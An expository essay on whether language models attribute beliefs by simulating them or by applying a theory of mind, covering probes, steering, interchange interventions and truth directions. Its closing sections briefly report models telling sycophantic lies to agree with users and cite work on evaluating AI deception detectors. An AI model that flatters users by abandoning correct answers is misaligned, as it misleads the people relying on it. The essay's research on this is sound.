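# Whether language models attribute beliefs using their own world-knowledge machinery

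## The question and the tools for answering it

Mindreading, or theory of mind, is the capacity to work out what others believe, want and feel. Large language models, which are neural networks trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, now answer many questions that seem to require this capacity. Given a short story, a capable model can usually report what a character believes, even when the character is wrong. The model may alter its inputs to fit the character's situation and then run the same machinery that produces its own answers about the world, or it may draw on separate knowledge about how minds work. Philosophers and psychologists have debated much the same question about humans since 1986.

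### Noor's pitcher

A simple story illustrates the problem. Noor, a barista, is making a cappuccino for a customer who asked for oat milk, so she fills a pitcher with it. While she isn't looking, a coworker swaps in almond milk. Noor still believes the pitcher contains oat milk, but it now contains almond milk. To answer questions about both her belief and what is really in the pitcher, a model has to keep both answers available.

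The story comes from BigToM, a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) for social reasoning. Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models*, built it from a causal template with slots for what a character wants, perceives and believes, and for an event that changes the situation, whether or not the character sees it. GPT-4 filled the slots for 200 scenarios, each with 25 versions, for a total of 5,000 items. Two versions of Noor's story have almost the same wording, except that in one she sees her coworker swapping the milk and so has a true belief, while in the other she doesn't see it and has a false belief. A control version replaces the swap with an irrelevant event, such as a musician starting to play.

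The version with the unseen swap is a false-belief task, which asks what a character believes after missing a change. In the classic form, which psychologists devised for children, Sally puts a ball in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child must predict where Sally will look. A child who can only report where the ball really is points to the box. Some language models have made the same kind of mistake. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) tested Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on BigToM. The model chose the right belief in 95% of stories where the character saw the change, but in only 33% where the character did not. Guessing between the two options would have scored 50%, so the model was mostly answering with the real state of affairs. GPT-4 scored 99% and 98% on the same two conditions.

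A high score on a theory-of-mind test does not show how a model produced its answers. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish two meanings of the claim that a model "has" theory of mind. It can mean that the model's answers match human answers, or that the model computes them the way humans do. They draw an analogy to a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot appears in view, which passes the mirror test for self-recognition without recognising itself.

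There are two main accounts of how people do this computation. According to simulation theory, we attribute mental states by running our own mental processes on pretend inputs and assigning the result to the other person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who predicts her opponent's move by imagining herself on the other side of the board and deciding what she would play. In Noor's case, we would set aside the swap, ask ourselves what is in the pitcher, get "oat milk", and attribute that answer to Noor.

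Theory-theory holds that we attribute mental states by applying a body of knowledge about how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes that knowledge as a network of principles about attitudes such as belief and desire and how they relate. One such principle might be that people who miss a change go on believing what they believed before, and "oat milk" follows directly from it.

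Both routes end at the same answer, oat milk, so counting a language model's right answers won't show which route it takes. To find out, researchers have to look at what happens inside the model between the story and the answer.

### What a transformer does with the story

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers that may be thousands long. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) explain in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that the vector at each position then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and each position has its own. After the final layer, the network converts the vector at the last position into a score for every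 possible next token.

Attention heads and multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position, which represents the information to look for, and keys at earlier positions, which represent the information available there. Where the query and a key match well, the head copies content from that earlier position to the current one. If the prompt ends "Noor believes the pitcher contains", for example, heads at the last position can copy information from "oat", "almond" and "does not see". MLPs work within a single position, where they combine the information the heads have brought in and add associations the model learned in training.

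Attention heads cannot read later positions in the text, so the network processes the middle of the story without access to the question at the end. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) point out in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* that this favours storing labelled information at positions along the way and retrieving it once the question arrives, rather than settling every question that might come up. It therefore matters a great deal where in the text, and at which layer, a researcher measures something. For example, the information about the swap may be present at the word "almond" from early on but reach the final position only in the upper layers.

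Most of the methods below also assume that models represent many properties as directions in the space of activations, which are the numbers the network computes while it runs. If there is a direction for "this statement is true", a vector that lies far along it represents the statement as true. Beckmann and Queloz call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis. It has a good deal of support, but nobody has shown that it holds for everything a model represents.

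### Stored facts and described facts

"World knowledge" can mean two things in a language model. It can mean facts stored in the model's weights, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, such as the fact that Paris is the capital of France. It can also mean facts the model learns from the prompt and keeps only in its activations, such as the fact that the pitcher in the story holds almond milk. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) calls the first kind of storage parametric memory and the second activation memory.

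The mechanisms differ as well. According to Beckmann and Queloz, models recall stored facts mostly through their MLP layers. For example, a strong "Golden Gate Bridge" signal enters the layer, and fixed weights connect it to "in San Francisco". Nothing in the weights connects Noor's pitcher to almond milk, so the model has to get that link from the coworker's action and carry it forward through attention.

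The two sources can also conflict. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models prompts such as one that states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. Larger models tended to give the memorised answer more often, but rewording the question could shift a single model's reliance on memory by 80 percentage points or more. A model's answer to a plain question therefore does not always show what its weights store or what the prompt told it.

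The distinction determines what a positive result would mean for simulation theory. Most of the evidence on belief attribution in language models concerns described facts, such as which milk is in the pitcher or what colour someone painted a cup. If a model used the same components for Noor's belief and for the pitcher's real contents, that would tell us something about how it tracks a described situation. It would not show that the model handles a character's belief that Paris is in Italy with the weights that store Paris's real location. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since even Noor's story relies on some stored knowledge, such as the fact that the two milks look alike in a pitcher, but the stories test that knowledge only incidentally.

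### Reading activations

Researchers can show that a model's activations contain certain information by recording them. To show that the model uses that information, they have to overwrite the activations and see whether the answer changes.

The standard recording tool is the linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to read a property from activations. Take Noor's story with the unseen swap and add the sentence "The milk pitcher contains almond milk." The sentence is true of the world and false by Noor's lights, so it gets one label for each. Zhu and colleagues did this for many BigToM stories, recorded the output of each attention head at the last token, and fitted

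p = σ(w · x + b).

Here x is the vector of activations, w contains a weight for each activation, b is a constant, and σ converts the total into a probability that the statement is true. They fitted one probe to labels for what is true in the world and another to labels for what the character believes. If a probe correctly labels stories that weren't used to fit it, a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover the property.

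Probes can mislead because a classifier with enough capacity may learn the task itself instead of finding an answer the model had already worked out. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a case in which a probe's accuracy was nearly as high on a control task with arbitrary labels (91.9%) as on a real linguistic task (97.5%).

The more serious problem is that a model can contain information that it doesn't use. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed this and other criticisms of the method, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, still urge caution about what to conclude from the presence of information alone. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found that a probe that reads truth from the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct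 drew on a good deal of information that the model hardly used. They broke the model's activations into thousands of features and ranked these twice, by how heavily the probe weighted them and by how sensitive the model's own true-or-false answer was to them. The top of the two lists overlapped by only about 12%. Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe shifted the probe's reading more, but flipped only about 6% of the answers, compared with 1% for random features.

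### Changing activations

Steering is the crudest way to change activations. It adds a vector v at some strength α, so that the activation h becomes h + αv, and the model then runs as usual. Zhu and colleagues took the direction that their probes associated with "true for the character, false in reality" and added it to the most informative heads of Mistral-7B. Accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 33% to 66%. Random directions left it at 33%, so merely disturbing the activations did not explain the gain. However, accuracy on true-belief stories fell from 95% to 85%, in part because the model gave more unusable answers.

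Steering shows that the later layers respond to a direction. It is weaker evidence about what the model does without steering, because steering can produce activations that no ordinary text would. Beckmann and Queloz describe an extreme case in which researchers held the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the model's answers, but not that the model ordinarily uses it to answer questions about itself.

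In an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the model on two prompts, copies part of the internal state from one run into the other, and checks whether the answer changes as a hypothesis predicts. This keeps the model closer to normal operation, because the copied state comes from its own processing of another text. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of cases in which the answer changes as predicted.

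Prakash and colleagues applied the method to stories in which two characters each fill a container. In the original story the first drink is beer and the second is coffee, and the right answer is coffee. The other story introduces the characters in the opposite order and uses new drinks. Its right answer is tea, which is mentioned first. They copied the vector at the last position from the tea story into the coffee story, one layer at a time, in Llama-3-70B-Instruct. Above layer 56 the answer became "tea" in all 80 pairs they tried, so the vector by then contained the drink itself. Between layers 34 and 52 the answer became "beer", which is correct for neither story. The vector there evidently held something like "the first drink mentioned", and the model then looked up the first drink in the story it was reading. A probe that found "tea" or "coffee" somewhere in the network could not have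 revealed this intermediate step.

Copying a whole vector moves everything in it at once. To isolate one variable, researchers need to swap only the part that carries it, and that part need not line up with individual neurons. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network that computes "both inputs are 1". For inputs x₁ and x₂, its two hidden neurons hold, to two decimals,

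h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and it answers "true" when h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. Does h₁ carry the first input? Run the network on (0, 1) and replace h₁ with 0.60, its value for (1, 1). The sum is now 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54 and the answer is still "false", whereas changing the first input to 1 should have made it "true". Yet the network does keep the two inputs apart. It holds them at a 20-degree tilt to its neurons. Rotate the pair back by 20 degrees, swap the first coordinate there, rotate forward again, and the sum comes to 1.88, which gives "true".

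Their method, distributed alignment search, finds such a rotation automatically. It leaves the model's weights frozen and uses gradient descent, the same step-by-step optimisation that trains neural networks, to find a small set of directions whose interchange produces the predicted answers. This set is a learned subspace. In symbols, the swap is

h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base),

where P keeps only the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. Everything outside it stays as it was in the base run. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) extended the search to the language model Alpaca and removed the need to find the size of the subspace by hand.

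Steele, Wen and Han (2026) applied the method to belief in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*. Given a text in which Anna believes the cup is blue, their model answers "blue" when asked what Anna thinks. When they copy in a learned subspace of eight dimensions, out of thousands, from a run in which the colour is red, the answer changes to "red". Copying a random subspace has no such effect.

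The search optimises for exactly this flip, so success alone is not conclusive. A flexible enough search might construct a way to change the answer that the model itself never uses. Steele and colleagues therefore restrict the search to a linear subspace, test the subspace on items not used in the fitting, and check for effects that the training did not target, such as whether a subspace fitted to one kind of question also controls another. For some subspaces, they also erase them in a run with no swap and check whether the model's answers get worse.

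## What simulation theory predicts about a model's internals

Simulation theory is a family of proposals that differ on what has to happen inside the simulator. Robert Gordon and Jane Heal published the founding papers in 1986, and Alvin Goldman gave the fullest account in his 2006 book *Simulating Minds*. A researcher would look for something different inside a language model depending on which proposal they were testing.

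### Gordon, Goldman and Heal

Gordon first applied simulation to decisions. *Folk Psychology* (Stich and Nichols, 1992) quotes a passage from his 1986 paper in which a person's practical reasoning system partly disengages from its natural inputs, takes in suppositions instead and "makes up its mind" what to do. The system is also disengaged from the mechanisms that carry out decisions, so the person doesn't act on the decision but uses it to predict what someone else will do. Simulation theorists call this running a process offline.

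Gordon had a simpler procedure for attributing beliefs, which he later named the ascent routine. The philosopher Gareth Evans had pointed out in 1982 that people work out whether they believe something by working out whether it is true. If someone asks whether you believe that Manchester is bigger than Sheffield, you think about the two cities rather than inspect your own mind. Gordon applies this to other people. You imagine being the other person, so that "I" refers to them, and then ask the question about the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his 1995 summary, in which O is the other person: "Reporting O's beliefs is just reporting what is there."

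Gordon (2025), in *Rethinking the Simulation Theory*, adds an account of what happens by default. When someone sees a puddle in the path, she stores it as a fact with no owner, and her planning system uses that fact both to guide her own steps and to interpret everyone else's. She can therefore credit other people with knowing about the puddle without first copying the fact over to them. To treat them as ignorant, she has to disconnect the fact from the planning system, and to treat them as mistaken, she also has to put an "as if" fact in its place. Noor's case needs both operations, disconnecting the fact about almond milk and adding an "as if" fact about oat milk.

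In Goldman's model, you first feed pretended beliefs into your own reasoning mechanism, which produces a pretended conclusion. You then introspect that state and classify it as a belief, and finally you judge that the other person has it. Gordon rejects the introspection step because it is wasteful and requires you to already have the concept of a belief. If Goldman's version holds for a language model, some late step should register the output as a belief and assign it to Noor. Gordon's version needs no such step, because once the model has shifted to Noor's position, its answer to the plain question is already its answer about her.

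In Heal's version of simulation theory, you work out what someone will think or do by thinking about the same subject matter they are thinking about. If you know that a friend wants sushi and believes she can order it from a certain restaurant, you can think about sushi and restaurants yourself and conclude that she will call the restaurant. Heal limits simulation to cases like this, where one thought gives a reason for the next. You can't predict a drug's effect on your friend's mood this way, because for that you need information about the drug.

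Heal also holds that we can know without experiments that simulation has a place in this kind of understanding, and she warned in 1994 against tying the theory to particular machinery. If the mind had one decision mechanism for real beliefs and another for imagined ones, and both followed the same logic, the imagined decisions would arguably still simulate real ones. Gregory Currie and Ian Ravenscroft replied in 2002 that a single mechanism is more economical, and that imagined beliefs plainly interact with real ones. Finding two separate mechanisms in a language model would still not refute Heal, so the predictions below follow Gordon and Goldman, who do make a claim about machinery.

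### Theory-theory and the hybrid

Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argued in 1992 that a child's understanding of minds is a theory in much the same sense as a scientist's. Children gather evidence about people, form hypotheses and revise them when their predictions fail. Other theory-theorists think that much of the knowledge is innate and matures in a dedicated part of the mind. Either way, the knowledge is mostly tacit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests, as an example of one of the theory's principles, that someone who wants an outcome and believes an action will bring it about will decide on that action, other things being equal.

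Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich, who had opposed simulation theory in 1992, developed a hybrid in their 2003 book *Mindreading*. Besides stores for beliefs and desires, they propose a Possible World Box, which holds representations of what the world would be like if some supposition were true. These have the same format as beliefs, so the ordinary inference mechanisms can work on them, while an updating mechanism removes from the box any real beliefs that clash with the supposition. People use the box for pretend play, hypothetical reasoning and mindreading. In mindreading, they use it to build a model of what another person believes. Most of the mindreader's own beliefs go in by default and are then corrected using specialised knowledge about minds, such as who can see what. In Noor's case, the mindreader uses a piece of theory to recognise that she missed the swap, and ordinary reasoning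 for the remaining steps.

### Four predictions

The original question about Noor can't separate these accounts, because a model can answer it by copying "oat milk" from the text. Suppose instead that the customer asked for oat milk because of a nut allergy, and the question is whether Noor thinks the cappuccino is safe for him. The answer isn't in the story, so the model has to infer from oat milk that the drink contains no nuts, and from there get to "safe", even though the model itself represents the drink as dangerous.

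| Working part | Simulation theory | Theory-theory | Hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altered input | The model assembles the situation as Noor has it and passes this to its ordinary machinery. | The model represents facts about Noor, such as that she missed the swap, and applies principles to them. | The model assembles Noor's situation, and knowledge about minds determines what goes in. |
| Same process | The components that lead from "oat milk" to "safe" on a plain question do the same for Noor. | Knowledge about believers does the deriving. | As in simulation theory. |
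| Quarantine | Something keeps "oat milk" and "safe" out of the model's own view, and sometimes fails. | The content occurs only within "Noor believes that", so it needs no further barrier. | A separate store holds suppositions of every kind, including fiction and hypotheticals. |
| Attribution | A late step assigns the result to Noor (Goldman), or the plain answer serves as it is (Gordon). | The result is about Noor from the start. | A late step assigns the result to Noor. |

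The altered input is the weakest of these tests by itself. The model must register what Noor saw on every account, so finding that information inside the model favours none of them. The accounts differ in how the model then uses it. If the model simulates, its later layers should be able to use its internal state after reading about Noor's false belief in place of its state after reading a story in which the pitcher really does contain oat milk.

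Simulation theory's central prediction is about process, and it can be tested directly. The test is to disable the components that the model uses to get from "oat milk" to "safe" on a plain question, then ask about Noor. Simulation theory and the hybrid predict that the answer about Noor will get worse too. Theory-theory allows that it may not, to a degree that depends on what the theory contains. Hardly anyone would want a theory of minds to include the fact that oat milk has no nuts, since the theory would then have to duplicate everything the model knows about the world.

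Quarantine has to let real beliefs into an imagined scenario while keeping the scenario's conclusions out of one's real beliefs. Currie and Ravenscroft's argument about imagined beliefs shows why. If you imagine that Rome is in France, and you really believe that people in France speak French, you can conclude within the scenario that people in Rome speak French, but you must not come to believe it for real. Goldman expects quarantine failures because holding back one's own beliefs is demanding. People do tend to assume that others know what they know, a bias psychologists call the curse of knowledge. Quarantine would also fail if the character's belief leaked into the model's own view.

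For attribution, the contrast is mainly in timing. A model that simulates in Goldman's way should represent a conclusion about the pitcher before it represents one about Noor. Gordon's version doesn't require this second stage, so failing to find it would be evidence against Goldman's version but not against simulation theory in general.

### Shared content and shared process

Steele, Wen and Han found a value slot used both for what a character believes and for what is actually the case. Simulation theory predicts this sharing, but so does theory-theory. Representing Noor's belief that the pitcher contains oat milk involves representing oat milk, and a network that can already do that would gain little from learning a second representation for other people's beliefs.

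Philosophers met the same problem when they tried to define simulation. Goldman proposed that one mental state simulates another if it resembles it and has the function of doing so. Susan Hurley objected in 2008 that a theory could also produce the resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Rosanna the Super-Reasoner, who pictures a yellow banana by using her detailed knowledge of vision to work out what the image would be like. Her image resembles what someone looking at a banana sees, but her visual system had no part in producing it. Hurley concluded that simulation means reusing the same mechanism. Goldman replied that reuse isn't enough, because someone who uses their visual system to picture a bridge is not simulating a person who is looking at a banana. The entry therefore defines simulation as requiring both a similar result and the same mechanism.

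*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a theory of mind is a small programming language for describing agents. Its example is memo, a working language with statements such as "knows", "thinks", "wants" and "chooses". The theory is in memo's compiler, which turns these statements into calculations. The compiler contains rules for how agents choose between actions and revise their beliefs, and it rejects programs in which an agent acts on information it lacks. It contains no facts about milk, walls or anything else outside psychology, so the programmer has to supply them.

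Chandra and colleagues apply it to a classic test in which a child discovers that a candy box contains a pencil, then has to say what a friend outside the room will think is inside. The statement `friend: knows(box.contents)` links the friend to the observer's own variable, which holds "pencil". The observer therefore predicts that the friend will guess "pencil", which is the mistake three-year-olds make. The statement "thinks" instead creates a second variable, which can hold "candy" while the observer's variable still holds "pencil". Chandra and colleagues also describe a reduced language, memo-junior, that has "knows" but not "thinks". It can represent people wanting different things, but not a false belief.

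Memo is a fully explicit theory of mind, yet it reuses the observer's own content whenever the other person is right. It does this with "knows", which runs faster and takes less memory than "thinks" and appears 87 times in the documentation's 24 example models, compared with 43 for "thinks". This is very close to Gordon's default of facts without owners, which he argues requires simulation. He would say that a theory can only stipulate the default, whereas a simulator has it automatically because it leaves its inputs alone. That may be a good argument about economy, but a researcher recording activations would see shared content in both cases. Memo-junior, a theory with no means of representing false beliefs, also makes egocentric mistakes, so these mistakes don't have to come from a simulator failing to quarantine its own beliefs. Either explanation would fit Mistral-7B's results on BigToM,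 where it gave the real state of affairs for most of the false-belief stories.

Drawing on world knowledge doesn't settle the question either. Chandra and colleagues connected memo to the language model DeepSeek v4 and gave it a puzzle about Travis, who lives in San Diego. He looks up which University of California campus his friend Rachel attends, then buys a plane ticket. The puzzle is whether he thinks she studies at Irvine. DeepSeek listed the campuses and estimated how attractive driving, taking the train and flying would be for each. It also wrote a memo program, which calculated from the plane ticket that Irvine, an easy drive away, was unlikely. The attribution depended heavily on the language model's knowledge of California, but a separate program inferred Travis's belief from his action.

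Evidence that could distinguish simulation from a pure theory-theory must therefore concern how the model derives the conclusion. If interfering with the route from "oat milk" to "safe" changed the model's plain answers and its answers about Noor in the same way, a pure theory-theory would have difficulty explaining the result. Aoki and Kawahara's direct test of whether a model maps a character's situation onto its own comes closest to this kind of evidence. Even a clear positive result would not rule out the hybrid, which also runs the ordinary inference mechanisms on a character's beliefs. To distinguish the hybrid from simulation, a researcher would have to examine how the altered input is produced and whether suppositions are stored separately.

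### The argument from error

Stich and Nichols based an objection to simulation theory on its implication that ignorance about psychology should not make predictions less accurate. If people predicted one another by running their own minds, any quirk in human decision-making would show up in the simulation even if the predictor didn't know about it, just as a model plane in a wind tunnel can do things the engineer's textbook never mentioned. If ignorance does lead predictions astray, then the predictions are "cognitively penetrable", meaning that they depend on what the predictor believes about minds, as theory-theory predicts.

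One of their cases came from the psychologist Ellen Langer. People who had chosen their own lottery ticket wanted more than four times as much money to part with it as people who had simply received one. Most people who hear about the experiment fail to predict this result. Rebecca Saxe extended the argument in *Against Simulation* (2005), stressing that the errors follow a pattern. For example, young children who know that a character is ignorant of something often predict that the character will get it wrong. A child who simulated ignorance would have no reason to prefer the wrong answer to the right one. The children seem more likely to be using a crude rule that not knowing means being mistaken.

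Simulation theorists reply that the process may be sound and the inputs wrong. Someone who only reads about a lottery, for example, may fail to imagine how it feels to have picked a ticket. This reply is reasonable, but it could excuse any error unless there is an independent way to tell when the inputs are wrong. Egocentric errors were supposed to be the positive evidence for simulation, since a simulator that poorly quarantines its own mental states would produce them, but memo-junior shows that they are not unique to simulation.

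Researchers can avoid this problem with language models because, unlike with human subjects, they can supply the input directly. They can write a version of Noor's story in which nobody swaps the milk, ask the model the plain question, and record its answer, including any mistakes. Then they can ask what Noor thinks in the original story. If the model is wrong about oat milk and nuts, simulation theory predicts that it will attribute the same mistake to Noor. A model applying a theory of belief would do so too if it used the same faulty fact, so quirks of reasoning are better evidence than factual errors. For example, if the order of the answer options sways the model when it answers for itself, it should sway a simulated Noor in the same way. A theory on which people believe what their evidence supports gives no reason to expect this. Conversely, if the model regularly gave Noor opinions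 that it would never reach from her evidence, blaming wrong inputs would be a weak defence of simulation theory.

### Does simulation collapse into theory?

Daniel Dennett argued in 1987 that simulation is a kind of theorizing. If he pretends to be a suspension bridge and asks what he will do when the wind blows, his answer depends on his knowledge of physics, and he saw no reason why pretending to have another person's beliefs should be different. Heal and Goldman answered that people resemble one another in ways that they don't resemble bridges. To find out what follows from another person's beliefs, Dennett only has to run the same kind of process himself. Frank Jackson objected in 1999 that Dennett would then have to assume that he and the other person are alike, which is itself a piece of theory. One reply is that simulation works because people are alike, whether or not anyone believes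 it, just as salt dissolves because of its molecular structure even if nobody knows any chemistry.

Heal and Goldman's answer depends on the simulator being similar to the person simulated, and a language model is not much like a barista. It cannot see or look away, so it can only have learned that Noor could miss the swap as a fact about people. This part of the task therefore looks like theory. The step from oat milk to "safe" looks less like theory, because the model needs only to draw the conclusions that people draw, which it learned to do from what people wrote. Dividing the task this way would be close to what Nichols and Stich propose.

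Martin Davies and Tony Stone (2001) examined a subtler version of the worry. A mechanism may embody a theory without stating it, if its causal structure mirrors the theory's. Your own reasoning system might then count as tacit knowledge of how people reason, and using it on Noor's behalf would mean applying that knowledge. This is a problem for research on neural networks, where the weights hold everything the model has learned and no clear line separates a rule from a process. The best response is to ask what the tacit knowledge is about. Machinery that leads from oat milk to "safe" embodies facts about food and would work the same way if nobody were in the story, whereas a theory of mind has to be about believers. So the two accounts still differ measurably on whether deriving Noor's conclusion depends on components that the matching plain question does not use.

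### Does GPT-4o lack a theory of mind?

If theory-theory says that mindreaders have a causal theory of minds, a language model that reads minds without one might seem to refute it. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) reports such a model. The paper tests the 13 May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o for three features that a theory should have. The model's predictions should combine beliefs, desires and costs systematically, carry over to new subject matter, and agree with its inferences from actions back to mental states.

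In their first scenario, a man stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each may contain apples, oranges or both, and he can't see inside. The researchers wrote out all 243 combinations of what the containers hold, what he believes they hold and which fruit he likes, and asked GPT-4o which container he would open. They took the probabilities it gave to "box" and "basket" as its prediction. A sensible agent walks to the basket only if he believes the box contains nothing but fruit he dislikes, so "box" is right in 85% of cases. GPT-4o's predictions matched a rule-based model of human reasoning more closely than they matched simplified models that ignored beliefs, desires or costs, including one that always answered "box".

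In a logically identical scenario, a man at a film festival chooses between a film that starts in 5 minutes and one that starts in 90, with action and romance replacing apples and oranges. Each case corresponds to exactly one fruit case, so a general theory should give matching answers. But GPT-4o's predictions of actions correlated at only 0.48 across the two scenarios. Its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78, and those about desires at 0.18.

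The test of consistency used Bayes' rule. In simplified form,

P(belief | action, desire) ∝ P(action | belief, desire) × P(belief).

Suppose a model predicts that a man who dislikes oranges will walk to the basket with probability 0.9 if he believes the box contains only oranges, and with probability 0.1 if he believes it contains only apples or both fruits. If the three beliefs are equally likely beforehand and he walks to the basket, the model should assign a probability of 0.9/1.1, or about 82%, to his believing that the box contains only oranges. GPT-4o's direct answers did not match the inferences its own predictions implied. Muchovej and colleagues also used a more lenient test, checking only whether GPT-4o would predict the action from the mental state it had inferred. GPT-4o again fell short of full agreement, and they conclude that its predictions and inferences are unrelated.

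That conclusion seems too strong. *Large Language Models Show No Coherence Across Different Theory of Mind Tasks* (Muchovej, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that GPT-4o passed the lenient test on the film scenario in 81% to 89% of cases. Because the prompts pair every situation with both possible actions, picking the missing mental state at random would succeed about half the time. GPT-4o did much better, so its predictions and inferences have some connection, though a much looser one than a single causal model would produce.

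Theory-theory is a claim about people, so a machine that answers similar questions by other means does not refute it. The strong form of theory-theory, in which one general theory runs in both directions, fares badly as a hypothesis about GPT-4o. A loose collection of rules about minds, each tied to familiar subject matter, could still produce this mixture of success and inconsistency. Hu and colleagues treat a theory-like computation as only one way to attribute mental states, and they list simulation among the alternatives.

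The result gives simulation theory little support, however. On Gordon's account, people explain an action by trying out hypothetical inputs on the same planning system that produces their own actions, so a simulator's predictions and explanations should also agree. The loose agreement between GPT-4o's predictions and explanations is therefore about as much evidence against a single simulated planner as against a single theory. The researchers collected these answers in November 2024 from one model, now several generations old. They expected other language models to behave similarly but did not test any.

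## Reading the model's own view and a character's view from its activations

According to simulation theory, a model works out Noor's belief with the same machinery it uses for its own answers. Testing this claim requires measuring both the model's own view and Noor's. Noor's view is easier to define than the model's but harder to find in the activations.

### The truth direction

From 2022 onwards, several groups looked for a truth direction, a direction in activation space along which true and false statements separate. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, trace the idea to Burns and colleagues, who searched without any labels for a direction that treats a statement and its negation as opposites. Marks and Tegmark used labelled statements and a simpler recipe:

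t = (average activation for true statements) − (average activation for false statements).

Li and colleagues showed in 2023 that pushing activations along a direction of this kind makes a model's answers more truthful.

A network trained to predict text may learn to separate truth from falsehood because true statements tend to appear near other true statements, so tracking how reliable a text has been so far improves its predictions. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyzes this mechanism in a simplified transformer. The transformer makes more confident predictions from its stored knowledge when the context is truthful and, as a by-product, separates true from false statements linearly. On this account, the truth direction helps the model predict what comes next in a text, so readings along it might well change with the kind of text.

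A direction that separates true from false statements also doesn't necessarily show what the model treats as true. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like. Accuracy requires the readings to be mostly right where the model should know the answer. Coherence requires them to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. For example, a model that scores "the pitcher contains almond milk" as true should score its negation as false. Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work across subjects. Use requires the model to use the representation to produce its output, which researchers can test by altering the representation.

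Each criterion can be met to a greater or lesser degree. High accuracy alone is weak evidence that a probe detects truth, because other properties coincide with truth on any test set, such as being true and easy to verify online. An early probe by Azaria and Mitchell scored over 80% on common facts. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%.

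Later results are mixed. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that truth directions are reliable mainly for recalled facts and break down when the model must compute and hold intermediate results to judge a statement. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) fitted probes to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truths. A probe for any one of these worked well on the others. But on sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its earlier answer to agree with the user, the probes ranked an honest answer above a lie only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

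A probe fitted to all the data together worked for every kind of truth, so that model does have a general truth direction. But the model may not rely on it. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, while steering along the general direction made it slightly less confident in them. By Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria, the general direction does well on uniformity and poorly on use.

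### A view that moves with the context

Herrmann and Levinstein left open how stable a model's beliefs should be during a conversation. Some change is plainly right. *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) defines a belief shift as a change in a model's stated answers or actions after it takes in more context, which would include the change when a model reads that a coworker swapped the milk. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that truth probes respond to premises in the prompt, and that moving a premise along the truth direction can also move the conclusion that depends on it. But context that should have made no difference often changed the probes' readings too.

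Other shifts look less like learning. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a factuality direction to yes-or-no answers in Gemma 3 27B. They replayed a scripted conversation in which the model's side praised the spiritual power of chakras and ended by describing itself as a god. The readings for basic science questions held roughly steady, but those for questions about chakras flipped, so that factual answers now looked false and vice versa. The model's actual answers changed too, from 78% correct on the chakra questions before the conversation to none afterwards. When the model played both sides of an argument, the readings swung back and forth as it switched roles. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun changed them very little.

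Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a similar contrast in behaviour in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. If a prompt tells Gemini that it is Qwen, another developer's model, it is very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling Gemini to pretend to be Qwen does not have this effect. They conclude that the first prompt probably changes what the model believes about its identity, and that researchers should not assume a belief measured in one context carries over to another.

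Within a single context, a model's answers can still be consistent enough to justify saying it has a view. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in each of three areas, including screening for kidney disease and the hidden-role game Werewolf. Some questions asked for a probability, others for a decision or a bet. They inferred a single number, the model's degree of belief, from its answers to some of the questions and used it to predict the rest. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked the answers correctly 80% to 95% of the time. The number changed when the model reasoned about a case first, so it too is specific to a particular run of the model.

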